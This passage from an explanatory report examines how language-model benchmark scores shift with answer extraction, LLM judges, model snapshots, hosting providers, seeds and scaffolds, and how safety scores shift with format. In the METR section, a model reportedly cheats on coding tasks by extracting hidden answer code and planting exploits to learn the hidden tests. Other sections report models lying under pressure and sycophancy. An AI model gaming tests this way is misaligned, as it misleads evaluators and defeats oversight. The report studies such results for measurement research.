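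Scoring mathematics also requires the harness to recognise the same value in different forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which the stored answer was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672. The two are exactly equal, but a checker that required an exact match marked the reply wrong.

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how large the combined effect of such errors can be. A later version of the leaderboard included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school and university-level questions. In July 2024, a forum user called invalid-access asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a strong open model, scored only 2.72 on them.

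The leaderboard's program failed in several ways:

- It looked for the answer after the words "Final answer is", so it found nothing when a model put its answer in a box, as many do.
- It could not convert some answers into symbols, including matrices, intervals and "100%".
- It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this program with a new one, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. Scores rose by an average of 4.66 percentage points, or about 61 more problems per model. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because those models usually box their answers. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same.

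Math-Verify makes mistakes too. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers. It also works poorly on subjects other than math. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that a checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers from many fields that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The checker did worst on answers written as lists or plain text.

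Number formats also vary by language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a public extraction function for MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. The function treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. A German reply of "2.000", meaning two thousand, would become 2.

### How often extraction goes wrong

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the scoring error from pattern matching on 36 open models and 15 tasks. They told every model to end its reply with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared the harness's marks with those of a language model that agreed with human graders on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212 judgements.

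On mathematics, the harness lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 30.4 percentage points, almost entirely because it could not find an answer in the reply. On multiple-choice tasks, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points. It nearly always found the model's answer, but the text did not match the stored one, for instance because the model wrote more than was needed. As a result, Qwen-3 32B fell 18 places out of 36. Gemma-3 4B, whose score was not lowered, rose six places.

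Such large errors are not inevitable. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark built from South Korea's university entrance exam, compares extraction rules with an LLM judge on questions with integer answers. The two agreed on 99.96% of the 44,982 runs where the reply contained a boxed answer or only the answer. Looser rules, which pick a number out of an answer-like phrase or the last line, produced 463 of the 483 disagreements. Those rules were needed for 46% of replies when the models reasoned first and 26% when they did not.

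In *ABCD* (2026), most of the models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, followed the requested answer format in over 95% of replies. Two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70% to 80%. A study that extracted answers only by matching that format would therefore score most models fairly and penalise those two heavily.

Most of the studies above mark unreadable replies wrong. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them from its accuracy figure because it attributes them to faults in the model rather than the parser. That seems to be a reason to mark them wrong, since a model's faults would normally count against it. The choice hardly matters in that study because its parser succeeded on 98.7% of a sample of replies. If 80% of the readable replies are right, counting the unreadable ones as wrong lowers the score only to 79%, but it would lower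 the score to 60% if 75% of replies were readable.

Some replies contain no answer because the model reached its token limit first. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, varying only the token limit.

| Token limit | Replies cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed the final answer on only 7 of the 1,319 questions. With the reasoning mode on and a limit of 256, however, the model used every token for reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. At a limit of 4,096, the reasoning models that Jo and colleagues tested still had not finished reasoning on 2.8% to 6.8% of questions, mostly because they had started repeating themselves.

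Such limits may explain some disagreements between leaderboards and papers. In *WizardMath scores on GSM8k are much lower on the new leaderboard*, a user reported that WizardMath models scored between 2 and 12 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while their developers reported 64 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 81 for the 70-billion one. The user checked the failed items and found replies that stopped before the answer. Nobody in the thread measured how much of the gap these replies explained.

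### Using a language model as the grader

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer however the model phrases it, which removes most of the parsing problems above. But the score then depends on which model is the judge. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 14B judged 99.0% of GSM8K replies correctly, while the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 judged only 71.2% correctly. A poor judge can also make more errors than a simple rule. In the study with the 448/15625 example, a rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers out of 500 items and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

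If the judge gives a numerical grade instead of marking a reply right or wrong, the evaluator also has to pick a threshold. JudgeLM, a family of models trained for grading, scores replies from 1 to 10, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues counted any grade above 5 as correct. Counting only grades above 7 as correct would fail every reply graded 6 or 7 and lower the published accuracy for the same replies.

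Current models are much better judges, at least when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models mark 600 replies to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. They combined each judge with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 designs. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Reasoning effort made almost no difference.

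The judges differed more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points.

Those percentages are shares of a small number of errors, so their effect on a published score is much smaller. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors in 600 marks. At 81.3% leniency, about 17 of those errors accept a wrong answer and 4 reject a right one, so the tested model's score is about 2.2 pp too high. At 52.4%, the errors nearly cancel and the score is about 0.2 pp too high. If the error rate stays the same, changing the judge's prompt moves the score by about 2 pp. A 56-point change in leniency, the largest they found between judge models, would move it by about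 4 pp, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

The true error rate is probably higher than 3.5%, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it. On the 47 replies with less agreement, two judges that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts 36.5% of the time. Judges were also less consistent on a matter of opinion, how toxic a sentence was. Changing only the rating scale moved their average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range.

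A comparison can be unfair even if the same judge scores every model, because the judge may make different mistakes on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through a case where one judge grades attacks on two equally safe chatbots. The judge misses some successful attacks on the first and wrongly reports successes on the second. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, so the first chatbot looks safer. Safety tests rely heavily on automatic graders, and swapping one refusal classifier for another has reversed some findings.

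### When a model cheats

On many software tasks, a test program checks the model's work, so the evaluator doesn't need to extract an answer from a reply but still has to define success. That definition largely determined a result published in June 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day, then estimates the horizon from how consistently the model finishes each one. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) adds that the figure does not measure how long the model itself can keep running.

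METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In other cases, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

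METR calculated the horizon under three treatments of these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same model and the same set of tasks, yet the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. The standard rule makes sense for measuring whether the model does the work it was given, but it may understate what the model could do if it had tried the task honestly. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for problems it avoided solving. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this strong, which is why that interval is so wide. The 270-hour horizon is also an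 extrapolation, because it is far longer than any task in the suite.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its overall judgement, based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, was that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might also have changed the horizon.

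Because METR published all three figures, readers can see how much the result depends on the scoring rule. If it had published only the standard 11.3 hours, someone comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with older models would have had no sign that the treatment of cheating could change the figure more than twentyfold. METR's changes to the series over time already complicate that comparison.

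## How much depends on the model version and how it was run?

A model's name in a results table may not specify the snapshot, the reasoning mode or effort level, the host or the scaffold. The company hosting the model may store its weights, the numbers learned in training, at lower precision to save memory (quantization). The scaffold determines how much the model can remember from one step to the next. Changing any of these settings can change a score even if the prompt and the extraction rule stay the same, and scores also vary by chance.

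### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of a change between snapshots is more than three years old. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They set the temperature to 0.1 and left the system prompt at its default. GPT-4's results included these:

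| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime and composite numbers told apart | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programming problems solved, reply submitted as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programming problems solved, text around the code removed | 52% | 70% |
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Sensitive questions answered after a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% |

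The two programming rows come from the same replies. The prompt asked for code only, and the team submitted each reply unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a programming practice site. By June, GPT-4 had become worse at following the code-only instruction and had started putting code fences around its programs, which are rows of punctuation that tell a chat window to display text as code. Code fences are not valid Python, so the judge rejected programs that were otherwise correct. Once the team removed everything except the code, the June snapshot solved more of the 50 problems than the March one.

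The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using 500 numbers, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critical essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The essay also tested 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. The essay concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed.

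Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The March snapshot scored 84% on that set, well above the 50% it would have scored by always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, which are hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four composites in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March snapshot often spotted those. It also wrote out its reasoning when asked to, while the June snapshot replied with only yes or no. Without that request in the prompt, the March snapshot scored only 59.6%.

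The critics also distinguish capability from behaviour. A developer builds a model's abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, then adjusts how it responds through cheaper fine-tuning, which it can repeat. Fine-tuning may hide an ability without removing it, so a lower score does not show that the model has lost that ability. This is a good reply to people who said GPT-4 had become stupider, but it is less help to someone comparing two published scores, because a benchmark measures behaviour under one configuration, and that behaviour had changed.

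Randomness cannot account for all of the change. The March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of the questions on an opinion survey, while two runs of the same snapshot differed on 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June. As with Ku's shuffled answer options, the total score could hide part of the change. GPT-4's medical score fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

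The last two rows of the table matter most for safety research. The team labelled the replies to 100 sensitive questions by hand, then repeated the questions inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. If one paper had tested the March snapshot and another the June one, and both had reported only "GPT-4", readers would have seen jailbreak success rates of 78% and 31% with no explanation for the gap.

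### Testing one version and releasing another

A developer can also test a version that the public never gets. The LM Arena leaderboard ranks chatbots by having people choose between two models' replies. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, newly released as an open model, appeared there under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The blogger Willison (2025) quotes LM Arena's statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer. LM Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, said it would add the version that people could download, and changed its policy.

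Readers could tell from the word "Experimental" that the two versions might differ, but not that Meta had tuned the ranked one for the quality the leaderboard measures. That tuning made the ranking poor evidence about the downloadable model. Critics also accused Meta of using an internal build for other published Llama 4 results. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged those results.

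Safety testing raises a milder version of the problem. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that all its evaluations ran on "a near-final release checkpoint", meaning a copy of the model's weights saved late in training that was not quite the released version. The card does not identify the checkpoint, describe any later training, or report repeating any test on the final model.

Safety tests take time, so a developer that wants to publish the results on release day has to start before the model is finished. The difference between the tested and released versions is probably much smaller than between the two GPT-4 snapshots, which were three months apart. After the launch of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI changed five of the scores in its announcement. TNW reports that OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the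 checkpoint, the scaffold and the run.

A difference of a few percentage points matters more for some of xAI's results than for others. Grok 4 Fast scored 85.2% on a test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and 83% or 87% would support much the same judgement. On xAI's refusal test, the model answered 0.00 of the harmful requests, which means fewer than one in 200 because the figure is rounded to two decimals. If the released model answered 2%, the rate would be at least four times as high, and the model card's claim that the model refuses almost all harmful requests would look weaker. Outsiders can rerun the card's public benchmarks on the released model, but the refusal test is xAI's own.

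For the dual-use tests, which cover knowledge and skills that could help an attacker, xAI removed the model's safeguards to measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. Those scores do not predict how the product will respond to an ordinary user, and the card doesn't present them as if they did.

### Reasoning mode and effort

xAI sells Grok 4 Fast as one model that can reason before answering or skip reasoning for speed, and its card gives several scores for both modes. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure, it gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without. xAI then added a short instruction to the system prompt telling the model to be truthful. The rates fell to 21% and 54%.

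The instruction widened the gap between the modes from 16 to 33 percentage points, so the effect of reasoning under one system prompt may not be the same under another.

Comparisons can also include scores from reasoning levels that customers cannot buy. When OpenAI changed some scores after the Astra launch, it raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5% on a test called ExploitBench. TNW reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not offer commercially for that model. OpenAI said it was looking into reverting the change.

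### Seeds, temperature and hardware

A seed is the starting value for the random numbers used to pick tokens, so above a temperature of zero a new seed gives new replies. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. They varied most on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

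The size of the test explains much of this. Suppose a test has n items and the model solves item i with probability pᵢ. Over many independent runs, the standard deviation of the score is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

Items that the model always or never solves add nothing to the sum, while items it solves half the time add the most. For a model with average accuracy p, the result is at most √(p(1 − p)/n).

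One of the models was a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the DeepSeek model that Ku tested. It averaged 28.7% on the 30 AIME problems, so the standard deviation of its score between runs could be at most 8.3 pp. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 4.8 pp. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier problems, it averaged 84.9%, which limits the standard deviation to 1.6 pp. They measured 0.3 pp, though from only three runs. Averaging ten runs divides the standard deviation by about three, which would reduce 4.8 pp to 1.5 pp. The team recommends at least ten seeds on tests as small as AIME.

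These variations were large enough to be mistaken for progress. Several groups had trained the small DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and reported improvements. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15%. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models on the same software with ten seeds, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from. Of the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR was significantly better across the benchmarks, with 37.0% on AIME 2024.

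Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings used in the original reports, which ranged from 0 to 0.7 for temperature, 3,000 to 32,768 tokens for the output limit, and 1 to 64 runs per problem. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 shifted a model's average score by up to 15 pp, and changing top-p shifted it by up to 8 pp. The highest scores came at higher temperatures, where results were also less stable.

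They recommend tuning these settings separately for each model and comparing the models at their best settings. As with prompt formats, using one temperature for every model does not guarantee a fair test, so readers need to know the temperature used for each.

Scores can also depend on the computer used. The team ran the same models with the same settings on five computing clusters with different graphics processors. Scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 percentage points for an Open-RS model and 6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, even after averaging over several seeds. There is less evidence on harnesses. Switching between two harnesses left one model's score unchanged and lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%, but with three seeds per model, that drop could be due to chance.

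All nine models are small by current standards, and the worst results come from tiny tests. Results vary less on larger tests. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) repeated its main experiment five times at a temperature of 1.0, mostly on sets of 300 questions. The standard deviations were mostly 2 pp or less, and the four methods it compared stayed in the same order to within that noise. Only the sampling varied, so the check doesn't cover variation from hardware or the rest of the pipeline.

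*PROOF* (2026), a study of factual reliability, tested 37 combinations of seed, temperature, top-k and top-p on 18 model deployments with 1,849 questions. Individual scores changed by between −15.7 and +9.3 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between each condition and the baseline. Seeds and sampling settings therefore matter less when one team runs every model under the same conditions than when a reader compares scores from papers that used different settings.

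### One open model on many hosts

Anyone can download an open model, but most people use it through a provider that runs it on its own computers. The model's scores can differ between providers, even though they all start from the same published weights.

In August 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a range of providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that scores differed most on AIME 2025. Artificial Analysis averaged 32 runs per provider, all with reasoning effort set to "high". A different provider led on each of the three tests discussed in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a blog post by ndurner. The post puts Amazon's Bedrock service 6.3 percentage points below the leading provider on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Bedrock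 and Google's Vertex AI were both 10% behind the leader on AIME 2025, and Bedrock was 4.9% behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

Seeds are unlikely to explain the AIME gap. Each provider's average covers 960 marked replies (30 problems, 32 runs each), so its standard deviation is at most 1.6 pp by the formula above. Quantization, a wrong chat template or a bug in the provider's software could each have caused the gap, and the scores alone are not enough to identify which one did. ndurner adds that higher accuracies appeared later, which suggests that at least part of the gap came from a fault that somebody fixed.

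Artificial Analysis now publishes an "Endpoint Accuracy Index" that compares providers of gpt-oss-120b, 15 at the latest count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, calls bugs and instabilities at providers the biggest source of errors in evaluations, especially for newer models. Reporting the provider and the date of the run therefore matters most for early scores of a new open model.

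### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, published two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had run the same model on the same games through two harnesses that handle the model's memory differently.

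With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the older part with a condensed version (compaction).

An earlier experiment shows why this matters so much. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and its brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.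 OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number. ARC Prize's own results for Astra point the same way, however:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by 45 percentage points under the Standard harness but by only 3 under the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. More effort did not always raise the score, since Astra scored half as much at "low" as at "none" under the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

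ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and believes that a future AGI, an AI that can learn new skills as well as a person can, should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that evaluations should use the settings people get in its products, which keep reasoning and use compaction. Both positions are reasonable. A uniform scaffold can put a model at a disadvantage if it discards something the model learned to rely on in training. But if every provider supplies its own memory system, the ranking partly reflects how good those systems are. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores and label them.

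Many news reports dropped the labels and compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch story did the same. Astra led by 55 points when both models used the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement, but the mismatched comparison made the lead look like 92 points.

Other scaffolds can raise scores further. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code, and Astra built a small set of tools for each game. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools. ARC Prize says the PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, and the same is true of any score that depends on a scaffold.

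### When a model disappears

Even a study that reports all these settings can't be repeated if the model is no longer available. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) revisited his own test of whether models give the same answer when asked twice to describe the structure of a prompt. He ran the test between 30 May and 11 June 2026, using one commercial service that hosts open models. On 17 August he queried every model he had named, and ten of the fifteen no longer responded, including four of the eight in his main results table. The service had withdrawn three on 16 June, five days after his last measurement, and seven more on 15 July.

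Because these were open models, another researcher could in principle download the weights and run them on a different host, though that host might differ in the ways described above. Outside researchers can't do this after a company withdraws a model whose weights it never published. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who reported in 2024 that they could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003.

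In an earlier version, Sarkar had also claimed that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible on the service. But his software stopped waiting for a reply after 60 seconds and logged a failed connection, so a slow reasoning model could easily have looked unavailable. He then tested eleven models that were still available. Eight returned unusable output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, but all eleven gave valid answers when the limit was 8,000. He withdrew the claim, but could not establish what had gone wrong because the DeepSeek model in question had been retired in July.

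He also could not prove which weights had answered his requests while the models were still available. He asked for a model by name, and if the service had replaced it without notice, the change would have looked like ordinary randomness in the replies.

Sarkar was able to salvage the study because he had kept 293 of the models' raw replies. He could recompute most of his results from them, and he found mistakes in his own analysis without making any new model calls. Outsiders can also use saved replies to apply a different extraction rule or a different judge, but not to learn how a withdrawn model would have responded to another prompt or at another temperature.

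## Do safety scores change with the test settings too?

Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or refuses harmful requests. Their scores depend on the same settings as scores on other benchmarks, and the effects can be just as large. The most detailed evidence comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes).

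### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

Gringras ran six models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 items) tests social bias. A short passage mentions two people, and a question asks, for example, which of them was bad with computers. Some passages contain the answer. Others don't, and the model should then pick the option that says so.
- TruthfulQA (817 items) asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception.
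- The sycophancy items (500) introduce a user with particular opinions and ask the model a question on which the user has a view. The model gets the mark if it picks the option the user would not.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 items together) contain 375 harmless requests that sound alarming and 125 harmful ones. The model should answer the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones.

Only the last benchmark needs an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The others are multiple-choice, and the harness extracts the answer letter.

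Each model answered every item under four setups. The baseline was a direct call, with one prompt and one reply. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, over several steps. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the first answer, and the model could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the item into smaller questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

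Gringras publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. He kept 60,112 of the 62,808 replies. Most of those he dropped were 2,000 sycophancy replies that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Readers could not detect such a mix-up if a paper recorded only "Gemini".

The average safety score was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic lowered the score by less than the 2 percentage points that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

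These averages depend on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19.3 pp on TruthfulQA and about 8 pp on BBQ, raised them by about 8 pp on the refusal benchmark, and barely changed them on sycophancy. With fewer TruthfulQA items, the overall drop would have been smaller. Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This gap is less striking given that the benchmarks measure different things and some are much harder. Scores with direct calls averaged 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy.

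The critic's small average effect also obscures a large drop in accuracy, from 84.9% to 67.9%, on BBQ passages that contain the answer. On passages that don't, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic's instructions include looking for biased answers, among other faults, and models seem to have responded by choosing "can't be determined" even when the passage settled the question.

A follow-up test on 300 BBQ items supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the strength of the wording about bias in the scaffold's prompts. Mistral Large 2 scored 89.3% with the mildest wording and 66.7% with the strongest, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 95.0% to 94.0%. A paper that reports using a multi-agent scaffold without printing its prompts can therefore omit a setting that changes some models' scores by more than 20 percentage points.

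### The same questions without the answer options

After seeing the map-reduce results, Gringras suspected that the question format caused part of the drop. He designed a second experiment with 220 items, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Five models answered each version twice, once through a direct call and once through a scaffold that showed the whole question to several copies of the model and combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 replies. For comparison, he added general-knowledge questions from MMLU and ten factual questions about AI.

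| Benchmark | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 pp |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 pp |

Models looked safer but less knowledgeable when the questions came without answer options. The second scaffold made almost no difference here. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100 both with and without it.

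The size of the sycophancy gap varied a lot between models:

| Model | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 pp in one format and trails it by 15 pp in the other, so which model looks less sycophantic depends on the format a paper reports. BBQ has a similar but smaller problem. The models' multiple-choice scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7%, but all five scored at least 97.5% in the open-ended format, leaving little difference to rank them by.

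Gringras also scored the two formats differently. The harness extracted a letter from each multiple-choice reply, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended replies using separate instructions for each benchmark. The gap therefore reflects the whole test procedure, and a judge that was too lenient on bias or sycophancy would produce the same pattern. Gringras makes this point and says the gap does not show a change in the model's underlying safety.

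His checks on the judge are reassuring but limited. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ replies and found none that the judge had wrongly passed, but no person independently marked the open-ended replies. The lower MMLU scores show that the judge did not pass everything, though a judge could be strict about facts and lenient about bias. Some of the MMLU gap comes from questions that make little sense without their options. Removing three questions that referred to their options cut the gap for direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 pp.

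Gringras's figures give limited support to the suspicion that models scored better on BBQ in the open-ended format by hedging. On the 28 items whose passages contain the answer, models scored 99.3% in the open-ended format and 91.1% in multiple-choice, so most of the gap comes from questions where hedging is not the right answer. Across all 60 items, a classifier labelled 320 of the 600 open-ended replies as hedging, the same as the number of replies to passages without an answer. This suggests the models mostly hedged where they should have, although the saved data does not link the labels to individual replies.

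### Earlier work on the two formats

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, had already found a substantial gap between models' performance on multiple-choice and open-ended safety questions. They tested 14 models and concluded that several with a reputation for safety were poorly aligned in practice. They argued that these models had learned the style of a safe reply to an open-ended question but could not apply it to a question in another form. They proposed scoring models on how consistent they are across the two formats.

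If that explanation is right, the lower multiple-choice score reflects a real weakness. Gringras's results are consistent with it, but they could also come from a difference in grading or from the multiple-choice question showing the model the flattering answer. Neither study settles which score is better. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the open-ended score is more relevant to them, but a company that uses a model to pick from a fixed list needs the multiple-choice score.

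Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) defend multiple-choice safety tests in *SafetyBench*. Their benchmark has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories, drawn from Chinese and English sources, and a program can mark the answers cheaply and accurately. They report that a model's safety understanding, as measured by these questions, correlates with the safety of the text it generates. *SALAD-Bench* (2024) is a compromise that uses open questions and a multiple-choice subset made from them.

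Multiple-choice and open-ended scores can be correlated and still differ widely. If every model scored 20 percentage points higher on open-ended questions, the correlation would be perfect, but comparing one model's multiple-choice score with another's open-ended score would be badly misleading. In Gringras's sycophancy table, the rank correlation between the two formats is 0.8, although the top two models swap places. Five models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the example shows how multiple-choice results can separate weak models from strong ones without correctly identifying the best one.

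### How map-reduce lost the answer options

In map-reduce, the model first splits the item into smaller questions. Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, then answer one question each without access to the original item. A final call receives the original item, its options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

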